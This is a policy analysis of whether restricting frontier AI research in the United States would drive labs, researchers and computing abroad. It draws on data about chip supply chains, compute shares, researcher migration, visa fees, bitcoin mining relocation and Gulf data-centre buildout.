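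Condemnation has certainly faded for an earlier stage of the research, laboratory work on embryos. In 2015 Junjiu Huang, a Chinese biologist, reported the first edited human embryos, which were not viable and which he never meant to implant. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018) recounts that leading Western journals rejected his paper, partly on ethical grounds. Within five years other teams had published more than ten papers on similar work, and in many countries the controversy had died down.

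*New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two new studies that used base editing, a more precise method that changes a single letter of DNA at a time. As the technical objections weaken, it should become clearer whether disapproval or poor tools held scientists back. We would learn even more if a country legalised the procedure. If reputable scientists still stayed away, their professional norms would be a large part of the reason.

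AI companies would be unlikely to face the same disapproval from their peers. Dr He hid his work from the authorities because nearly every scientific body had warned against it, whereas leading AI laboratories openly use their models to help build the next ones. A country that banned automated AI research would therefore have to rely mostly on the law, at least until many more researchers thought the work was wrong.

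## Where frontier computing, researchers and capital are located

How much an AI company would give up by leaving the United States depends on how much of the world's computing, talent and money is there. By most estimates, the country has about three-quarters of the computing. It also has a very large share of the money, but a smaller share of leading researchers.

### National shares of computing

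Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 large AI systems from company announcements and other public records. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of these systems' combined computing performance and China 15 per cent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing, and Chinese systems are easy to miss. For that reason, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures, which run to July 2025, as a lower bound.

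A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), tracks AI chips instead of buildings, using customs records and Chinese production data. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the chips' computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, breaks the estimate down by year. The American share was 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. American companies have announced many data centres abroad, but so far the American share has risen.

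Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12 per cent even with the smuggled chips included.

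According to the estimate that ChinaTalk cited, the top American laboratories have 16 times as much computing as their Chinese counterparts. The gap between the two countries' total shares of computing is smaller, at a factor of about seven.

The largest sites are also American. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for November:

| Site | Power for computing hardware |
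|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 megawatts |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese site with 170 megawatts of power, 18 per cent of Colossus 2's. For scale, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The Chinese site has only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity. About a fifth of the site estimates are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

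### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The share located in the United States may differ, because these companies own data centres in many countries.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI. In December 2025 the five leading American developers together used roughly 6.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI used the most, at 1.74 million. If Stanford HAI's world total refers to about the same date, the five used a little over a third of the world's AI computing.

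One of the comparisons with manufacturing is weaker for AI companies that rent their chips. A cement company that moves abroad has to write off its kiln, but if OpenAI left, the owners of the chips it rents could rent them to someone else. OpenAI would still lose access to them and might owe money under its contracts. Moving would cost Google and Meta more because they own their data centres.

Subtracting 72 and 10 per cent from the total leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world, or around 3 million H100-equivalents. That is more than any single laboratory used in 2025, but it is spread over many countries, other customers already use much of it, and the same American cloud companies own some of it.

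### The chip supply chain

A laboratory that couldn't rent enough computing abroad would need new chips, and very few companies can make them.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing. Google designs its own with help from Broadcom, and Amazon works with partners such as Marvell and Alchip. The main alternative is Huawei in China. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an Epoch AI forecast that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

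TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those Nvidia designs. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses an older process. Heffernan quotes an estimate that 26 per cent of SMIC's most advanced chips worked in September 2026, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC.

Chip factories in turn depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it does not ship them to China. A Chinese manufacturer announced a much less advanced machine in 2023 but has never deployed it, so a full replacement for ASML is probably many years away.

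Finally, each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* calculates that this memory accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025. The Chinese company CXMT has begun producing an advanced version, but only on a small scale.

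Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia soon, largely because of memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that without foreign memory Huawei would produce around 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

China is the best available test of how long replacing this supply chain would take, because it has the money, the engineers and a strong reason to try. If China needs until 2030 or later, a smaller country that took in an American laboratory could not replace the supply chain in time to be useful. The laboratory would have to buy from the existing suppliers, which could readily serve a new location unless the US government stopped them.

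### Researchers by workplace and origin

Researchers are more evenly spread. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the American think tank MacroPolo, found that 42 per cent of researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. Of the same researchers, 47 per cent took their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States.

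Those figures are old for such a fast-moving field. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces a more recent count by The Economist, also based on NeurIPS, in which the United States and China again lead. Neither count represents the frontier laboratories' staff well, because many of their engineers publish little.

The figures show that the United States depends heavily on researchers from abroad. It has far more leading researchers than it educated, while China has far fewer than it educated. The figures don't show whether these researchers would move again, but foreign laboratories would already have a base to build on.

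### Capital

Goldman Sachs projected that the five big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). The figure for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance was about $102 billion. The same American companies, excluding Oracle, spent $413 billion in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024 (Quartz, 2026). These totals include spending abroad, so they are a better guide to who controls the money than to where it is spent.

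Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, though these figures exclude much of the Chinese government's support. Across all industries, American companies raised about $340 billion in venture capital in 2025, roughly 60 per cent of the world total, and European companies raised $58 billion, according to Crunchbase.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, are the most plausible source of money for a laboratory that moved abroad. Saudi Arabia's fund had roughly $900 billion in assets at the end of 2024. It could afford to build one or two large data centres, but matching a single year of spending by the five American companies would use up most of its assets, and much of its money is already committed to other projects.

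The American companies may need such investors too. In June Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or find outside investors, and a foreign government that provides the money can ask for some of the data centres in return.

### What replacing 1 gigawatt would take

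A laboratory that had to replace 1 gigawatt of American computing capacity abroad would need about 920,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes the same ratio of computing to power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, when its 1.9 gigawatts provided 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate, the true figure could be from 660,000 to 1.15 million.

The laboratory would need fewer chips than that, because newer ones are faster. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 each. The laboratory would need about 370,000 of these chips, a little under half of what Broadcom shipped that quarter. Manufacturers could make enough, but the laboratory would be competing for chips with customers who had ordered earlier.

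For the cost, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by Foxconn, which assembles AI servers. Scaling it up gives:

| | 1 gigawatt | OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 920,000 H100-equivalents | 1.74 million H100-equivalents |
| Cost to build | $47 billion | about $89 billion |
| Electricity per year | $1.3 billion | about $2.5 billion |

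Power and cooling equipment is a bottleneck, as well as chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by the research firm Bernstein in which generators, transformers, backup power and cooling make up about 19 per cent of the cost. That share of Foxconn's total would be roughly $9 billion. If the 1 gigawatt is for computing hardware alone, the site would need 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts in total, because cooling and other systems also use power.

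A year's electricity costs less than 3 per cent of the building price. A host country that offered it at half price would save the laboratory only about $650 million a year, so whether the host has enough electricity matters more than what it charges.

Construction would probably take close to two years. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, but most of the sites it tracks are in the United States, where builders are experienced. Starting with a half-finished site or an existing power station could shorten construction, while a weak grid could delay it. Competitors would keep growing during that time unless the same law restricted them. Epoch AI projects that a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach more than 2 gigawatts in 2028.

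The price alone would not stop a large laboratory. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, slightly more than Foxconn's estimate for the whole gigawatt, though OpenAI rents most of its computing and so does not have to pay the full cost of a building upfront. The two-year wait and the need for permission to buy the chips are harder to get around.

### How one new host could change the distribution

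Few companies can supply the chips, so a handful of governments could block a move if they cooperated. The United States has the most influence, through Nvidia, the cloud companies and the American technology that foreign manufacturers use. But it depends on Taiwan for chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them.

The same concentration means one government's decision can move a great deal of computing at once. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An export licence could help a third country just as much.

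Some possible hosts already have plans on that scale. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, has announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). If each is counted as 2.5 H100s, they would equal 1.5 million H100s, not far below all the computing OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A laboratory could do far more with that much computing in one country than with the same amount spread across a dozen. However, 600,000 is the announced maximum, and the US government could still withhold the chips.

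The present distribution could also change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at the same rate, it would be 6.25 times as large in two years, and today's chips would make up 16 per cent of it. The other 84 per cent has not been built yet, so companies could put it elsewhere.

Heffernan reports that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. A country with spare electricity could host some of the computing that America lacks the power for, but only with chips that the United States allowed it to buy, because Huawei makes far too few to replace them.

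## Whether leading AI researchers would emigrate

A country with enough chips to host a frontier AI laboratory would still need people who knew how to use them. Economists have measured how readily inventors and scientists move in response to tax differences, and researchers have tracked where leading AI specialists went as American immigration policy tightened.

### How inventors respond to taxes

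Economists express how migration responds to taxes as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose a country cuts its top tax rate from 60 to 50 per cent. An inventor who pays that rate now keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 40, which is 25 per cent more. If the elasticity is 1, the number of such inventors in the country rises by about 25 per cent, and if it is 0.03, by less than 1 per cent.

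*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) found roughly those two figures for foreign and domestic inventors respectively. The study used patents to follow inventors in eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000, focusing on the top 1 per cent, ranked by how often later patents cited their work. It compared these superstars with less successful inventors in the same country and year, who lived under the same conditions but were less likely to pay the top tax rate.

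The two groups differ so much mainly because most people stay in their home country. In simplified form, the model gives:

elasticity = 1.24 × (1 − probability of living in the country)

An inventor with a 98 per cent chance of staying at home has an elasticity of 1.24 × 0.02, or about 0.02. A foreigner with a 2 per cent chance of choosing the same country has an elasticity of 1.24 × 0.98, or about 1.2. Both care equally about tax, but the elasticity is lower for inventors at home because few of them were close to leaving.

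The estimates for a ten-point cut in the top rate also vary by country:

| Country | Change in domestic superstars | Change in foreign superstars |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.1% | 18.3% |
| Germany | 1.4% | 33.8% |
| Canada | 6.0% | 23.6% |
| Great Britain | 8.1% | 27.1% |

Britain therefore has more reason than the United States to worry that a restriction would drive away its own citizens.

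Suppose an American restriction bothered AI researchers as much as losing a fifth of their after-tax pay. Based on the American elasticities of 0.003 for Americans and 0.97 for foreigners, fewer than one of 500 American researchers would leave, while the number of foreign researchers would fall from 500 to about 403. Some of the missing 97 would be people who never came, because the elasticity measures how many foreigners are in the country and does not separate departures from missing arrivals. The example is only illustrative, because a researcher might mind a ban on frontier work far more than a pay cut, and estimates based on ordinary tax changes are a poor guide to so large a shock.

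Inventors at multinational companies responded more to tax differences, probably because they could transfer to another office. They responded much less to a country's tax rate if their company did a large share of its research there. For now, the second effect should help keep researchers in the United States, but it will weaken as the laboratories expand in London and elsewhere.

*The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) examines how "star" scientists move within the United States, where they need no visa and do not have to learn a language. It defines stars as scientists in the top 5 per cent by number of patents over the previous ten years. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1 per cent relative to another, the flow of stars towards it eventually rose by 1.8 per cent. But few scientists move in any year, so the number living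 in the state grew by only 0.4 per cent a year.

In 2006, for example, New York cut its tax rate on the top 1 per cent of earners from 7.5 to 6.85 per cent. Moretti and Wilson estimate that this brought in about three more star scientists a year, or 30 over a decade, which would increase the state's total by 2.6 per cent. The response to tax changes grew after the first year, so a short restriction would probably cause fewer departures than a long one.

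University scientists did not respond to personal taxes, perhaps because they cared more about colleagues and prestige. If AI researchers are similar, tax studies may underestimate how strongly they would react to losing their colleagues or experiments.

### Whether Chinese researchers have left the United States

Chinese researchers in the United States have already had strong reasons to leave. From 2018 they faced visa delays, proposals to ban all Chinese students, and prosecutions for espionage and related offences, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government.

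Most leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States stayed despite the pressure to leave. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 people who had first degrees from China, were working or studying at American institutions in 2019, and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates stayed long term, so the pressure made little visible difference to this group. With a sample of 100, the true share could be about seven points higher or lower.

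The larger change has been among people who never came, or who went home soon after their studies. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, examined authors at NeurIPS 2025. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 40.6 per cent of them worked in China, up from 27.1 per cent in the 2022 count described earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent.

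This does not mean that a tenth of the world's leading researchers left America for China. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) gives enough detail to see where the increase came from:

- 2022: 46 per cent of the authors took their first degree in China, and 57 per cent of those worked there, which is about 26 per cent of all authors.
- 2025: 57 per cent took their first degree in China, and 69 per cent of those worked there, which is about 39 per cent of all authors.

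People educated in China thus account for 13 of the 13.5 points by which China's share grew. Some may have returned after a doctorate abroad, since the figures record only the first degree and the current workplace. But a country's share can fall without anyone leaving it, and the share of the American workforce in the sample with Chinese first degrees has risen four percentage points since 2022. China's gain looks much more like a rival's growth than research flight.

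In June 2026 the Hoover Institution updated its analysis of the people who wrote the main papers of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China. This differs from the finding that researchers stay in America largely because the samples differ. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and counted how many left, whereas anyone who appears on a DeepSeek paper is already likely to work in China. The high return rate among DeepSeek authors therefore cannot show how many of their classmates stayed in America.

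DeepSeek did not need large numbers of researchers to leave American laboratories in order to build its models. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known careers, 145 had never held a position outside China. Even the original study, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that only 24 per cent of contributors had American ties, and that 63 per cent of those had spent just one year in the United States.

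### The American visa fee

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers abroad to get H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. The fee made it more expensive for companies to bring people in but gave nobody a direct reason to leave, so its effects are evidence about only part of what an AI restriction might do.

Petitions subject to the $100,000 H‑1B fee fell by about 87 per cent, according to government court filings cited by Bier (2026) in *DHS Is Adding Another $100K Tax on H‑1B Visas*. Bier writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the fee. Forum Together, which analyses immigration policy, quotes official figures showing 91 per cent fewer petitions at consulates between September 2025 and May 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Only a little over 700 petitions had included the payment by September 2026, according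 to Caldwell (2026) in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*.

But the fee mostly did not apply to the kind of person a frontier laboratory hires. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) estimated that the fee applied to about 60 per cent of registrations for the visa, but to only 16 per cent of those for Chinese nationals and 6.5 per cent of those for former foreign students. About 1 per cent of the workers covered by the fee had a doctorate.

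The laboratories also had plenty of money. *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's certified H-1B applications more than tripled between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's rose from roughly ten to nearly 60, while those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft fell steeply. These counts include promotions and transfers, so they do not show how many people arrived from abroad. *Trump’s $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026) quotes an immigration lawyer whose clients had all avoided the fee by hiring visa holders from other American companies or using other routes.

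A federal judge struck down the $100,000 H-1B fee in June 2026. Trump extended it for another year in September, but the government cannot collect it during the appeal, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. A separate proposal for a $103,265 fee would be a stronger test for AI, because it would also cover foreign students already in the United States who want their first H-1B visa.

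None of these figures show where the people who did not come ended up. They may have taken jobs in Toronto or London, or stayed at home.

### Recruitment schemes and exit controls

The best measurement of a recruitment scheme comes from Denmark, which from 1992 taxed foreign researchers and other highly paid foreigners at a flat 30 per cent for three years, when its usual top rate was about 60 per cent. Akcigit and colleagues compared Denmark with a weighted average of similar countries and estimated an elasticity of 0.7 for foreign inventors. They expected the elasticity to be higher for the best inventors, because the Danish data covered inventors of every quality.

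The evidence on current recruitment schemes consists mostly of individual cases. Universities abroad began recruiting American scientists after the Trump administration cut and delayed research grants in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump’s funding cuts* (2026) describes a marine scientist who moved from California to Helsinki and a government researcher who became a software engineer at the University of Birmingham. It also reports that people who completed physics doctorates in 2025 left the United States at the highest rate in 30 years, but that nobody can quantify the overall change. Most of its examples have nothing to do with AI. The marine scientist left partly because of delayed federal grants, a problem that well-funded AI companies do not have. The government researcher left because her agency no longer matched her values, especially after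 a request to remove references to climate change and diversity from websites.

China has offered foreign researchers special visas and grants, with little success. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* reports that the Carnegie study found that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one had made the reverse move. China seems to have done better at persuading its own graduates to stay, helped by companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot and by salaries that Damien Ma, who led the study, considers fairly close to Silicon Valley's.

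Semafor's *Reports* (May 2025) said that European and Gulf countries were increasing their efforts to retain talent, and that London was becoming a centre for AI safety work. It gave no count of researchers who had moved as a result. A Gulf state can offer money and, if Washington permits the exports, a lot of computing power. But it has fewer local researchers than China, so it would have to recruit many more people from abroad.

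Governments can also stop people from leaving. InfoCom reports that China now has rules allowing it to impose exit bans of months or years on citizens who break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security. These rules are not a general travel ban on AI researchers. Their effect would be hard to see in conference data, because better jobs at home and American visa barriers also keep researchers in China.

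The Soviet Union shows what a much broader exit control can do. Akcigit and colleagues found no significant link between tax rates and where the best inventors of Russian ethnicity lived abroad before the Soviet collapse in 1991. After the collapse, when Russians could leave, where these inventors lived responded to tax rates with an elasticity of about 1.2.

### Whether a restriction would itself make people leave

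Access to frontier work is a strong reason to move. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Chinese researchers who wanted such work had few opportunities at home five or ten years ago, but Chinese companies can now offer it. If the United States banned frontier work, the country would lose one of its main attractions, even for people who had put up with visa trouble to be there.

The alternative abroad has to be good enough, though. A researcher who left for a laboratory with a sixteenth of the computing power might run fewer interesting experiments than one who stayed and did permitted work on American chips. Colleagues matter too. Levine found that stem-cell scientists ranked collaborators well above state funding as a reason to relocate. A researcher who moves alone loses most of their colleagues, so the first departures from a laboratory are the hardest.

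Family, pay and citizenship mostly give researchers reasons to stay, but not equally. An American citizen with children at school can change projects and keep a high salary. Someone on an H-1B visa needs an employer to sponsor it, so if a restricted laboratory laid off its staff, some foreign researchers might have to leave even if they wanted to stay. The government could reduce these departures by letting them remain while they looked for other work.

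Many AI researchers publicly supported slowing development in 2026. Some would presumably stay under a restriction rather than move abroad to do work they consider dangerous. But it is unclear from public statements what share of laboratory staff agree, and a person can support a global slowdown while opposing one that binds only their own country.

Given these differences of opinion, the researchers most willing to emigrate would probably include many who thought the restriction was pointless or the danger exaggerated. A laboratory staffed by them might take fewer precautions than the one they left, which would make the relocated work riskier (a higher h in the break-even formula) even if few people moved.

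### How many departures would matter

One person can be enough to start a serious competitor. Yang Zhilin was among the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China. After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, he founded Moonshot in 2023, which has since raised more than a billion dollars and released some of the world's best open models. But he built them with a team, which he could hire from the large pool of researchers who had stayed in China.

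Seven DeepSeek papers give a rough idea of how many people a near-frontier project needs. They have 356 authors in total, 31 of whom appear on every paper. If knowledge is concentrated in people like those 31, a rival might learn a great deal by hiring two or three of them. It would still need several hundred other people to do the rest of the work, and computing power for them to use.

Suppose that each member of a laboratory's 31-person core team independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the country, about the rate at which the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied went to China over six years. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96 per cent, so a restriction is very unlikely to keep all of the laboratory's knowledge in the country, although existing laws may limit what emigrants can do with it. The chance that more than half leave is far below one in a million,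 so the core team would be very unlikely to reassemble abroad by chance.

This calculation is weakest in assuming that people decide independently. Researchers who have worked together for years may leave together, especially if a foreign company offers to hire the whole group and provide computing power. Mistral's founders came from two American-owned laboratories and then recruited former colleagues. A severe and lasting ban would make such offers more attractive to everyone on a team at once, so the risk of group departures is greater than one would estimate from individual migration figures.

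## Where restricted computing could go

A research team that left the United States would still need somewhere to run its experiments. Restrictions have moved large amounts of computing across borders twice in recent years. Bitcoin miners left China after a ban in 2021, and Chinese AI developers have rented chips in Southeast Asia because American export controls stop them from buying the same chips for use at home.

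### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners earn new bitcoins by running specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at the answer to a puzzle. China banned mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) tracked where the computing power went, using location data from mining pools, whose members combine their machines and share the rewards. Computing power is measured here in exahashes per second (EH/s), and 1 EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second.

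China's reported mining fell to almost zero in July and August. Worldwide computing power fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June. By 21 December it had nearly returned to its earlier level, at 194 EH/s, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 EH/s.

| | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 EH/s (35%) | 71.0 EH/s (38%) |
| China | about 0 | about 40 EH/s (21%) |
| Kazakhstan | about 22 EH/s (18%) | 24.8 EH/s (13%) |
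| Canada | 11.5 EH/s (10%) | 12.2 EH/s (6%) |
| Russia | 13.6 EH/s (11%) | 8.7 EH/s (5%) |

The ban probably explains between 18 and 30 of the 45 EH/s that the United States gained in mining power between June 2021 and January 2022. American mining was already growing before then, from 15.7 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.2 EH/s in June. If it had kept adding the same amount each month, it would have reached about 41 EH/s by January 2022, or about 53 EH/s if it had kept growing by the same percentage. It reached 71 EH/s, which is 18 to 30 EH/s above those projections.

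Some of that gain came from rivals replacing Chinese miners. The bitcoin network issues a roughly fixed number of new coins a day, however many machines compete for them. When Chinese miners switched off their machines, the remaining machines earned more, which encouraged foreign miners to expand. The location data don't show who owned the new capacity.

A good deal of mining also stayed in China. In September, reported Chinese mining jumped from almost nothing to 30.5 EH/s, or 22 per cent of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. They think many miners had kept operating and hidden their location until they felt safer. If so, China's true share never fell to zero, and some of the mining that other countries seemed to gain that summer was still in China.

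Covert Bitcoin mining has continued in China despite the government's very public ban. Bitcoin News cites an estimate by Luxor, a mining company, that China had 14 per cent of the world's mining power in late 2025. The world total had by then passed 1,100 EH/s, so China's share would be more than 150 EH/s, about as much as the whole world had in January 2021. Newer machines account for much of the increase since then.

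The host countries were less dependable than they first looked. Kazakhstan attracted many of the departing miners but then suffered repeated power cuts. Within months, its government had raised taxes on mining and begun closing unregistered operations. Russia had plenty of energy and a border with China, but its mining declined. The Cambridge researchers suggest that the Russian central bank's lobbying for a ban may have frightened miners away.

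AI clusters would be much harder to move than mining machines. Each mining machine works on its own and needs little more than electricity and an internet connection, so an owner can split a thousand machines between ten sites without losing any output. The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, so thousands of them must be installed close together with very fast links. That rules out the small, scattered sites where Chinese miners hid. Moving AI chips abroad could also require an American licence, which miners did not need to ship their machines to Kazakhstan. Six months is therefore closer to a minimum for moving restricted computing than to a forecast for AI.

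### Chinese AI training abroad

Chinese developers moved AI work abroad more quickly by using chips that other companies had already installed. American rules bar exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, but for years they let a data-centre company in Singapore or Malaysia buy them and rent them to Chinese customers. *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, by Jacobs, cites a 2025 Financial Times report that the two companies were training their latest models this way. The practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

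DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans and could still train its models in China. Alibaba, by contrast, now has six data centres in Malaysia, three of them in the southern state of Johor. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* also reports an October estimate by the Institute for Progress that computing rented abroad would make up about 24 per cent of China's total by the end of 2026, and 31 per cent a year later. Around three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, so China would lose roughly 18 per cent of its computing without access to that region.

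Washington was slow to close the gap. A Biden-era rule would have restricted such rentals, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025 before it took full effect. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever it operates. The law firm Hogan Lovells traces this requirement to November 2023. It covered only the supply of chips, so Chinese companies could still rent time on chips that somebody else owned.

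US limits on renting chips abroad began to look more likely in November 2026, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect Megaspeed of helping Chinese customers get restricted chips, but it denies diverting any illegally. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* reported that Chinese companies hurried to reserve foreign capacity before the rules changed. They feared the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. The bill, which passed the House 369 to 22 in January, would give the Commerce Department authority over remote use of restricted chips.

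The department acted first, with the November rule on chip exports and foreign data centres described earlier. The new measures also stop Chinese chip designers from using foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung. The start date for each part is less clear. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gives 19 November, while The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* says the measures take effect 90 days after publication and contain drafting errors.

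Alibaba and ByteDance show that a company can train an advanced model abroad while keeping its staff and headquarters at home, the second of the four outcomes set out at the start. They did this within months because the data centres already existed. But a foreign government had restricted them, and Beijing had no reason to object to their using better chips. The US government could still act against an American laboratory that trained its models abroad to escape an American law.

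### What the Gulf has built

People mention the United Arab Emirates (UAE) most often as a host. It plans to build a campus of up to 5 gigawatts near Abu Dhabi with American companies. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster, and its first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive at Khazna, the data-centre company in charge of construction, said that by August builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment. He expected to hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year. In late October, however, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that the first phase's progress was unclear and that everything beyond it was still only planned.

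The UAE's existing capacity is small by frontier standards. All its data centres together used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 megawatts. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of that year. At OpenAI's ratio of computing to power, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would provide about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what OpenAI used, though newer chips would provide more.

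Electricity is the UAE's main advantage, but the country does not have 5 gigawatts to spare. At full load, the campus's first gigawatt would use nearly three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres did in 2025, and the whole campus would use a quarter as much as the entire country. State-backed companies are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, as well as a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. The government can plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, while an American developer may wait years for a grid connection.

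Money is not the obstacle either. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, applies the minister's $30 billion figure to the full five-gigawatt campus, but Reuters applies it to the first gigawatt. Reuters is probably right, because the full campus would cost about $55 billion at the average UAE building cost of $11 million per megawatt, and that average seems to exclude most of the cost of the chips.

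Saudi Arabia is further behind. In Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026), the credit-rating agency S&P estimates that Humain, the company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, could have up to 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. But S&P expects most of the Saudi capacity to arrive late in the decade. It forecasts that the UAE and Saudi Arabia together will add 2 to 3 gigawatts by 2030, less than 2 per cent of the world's capacity. A laboratory the size of OpenAI in 2025 would need to rent nearly all of that.

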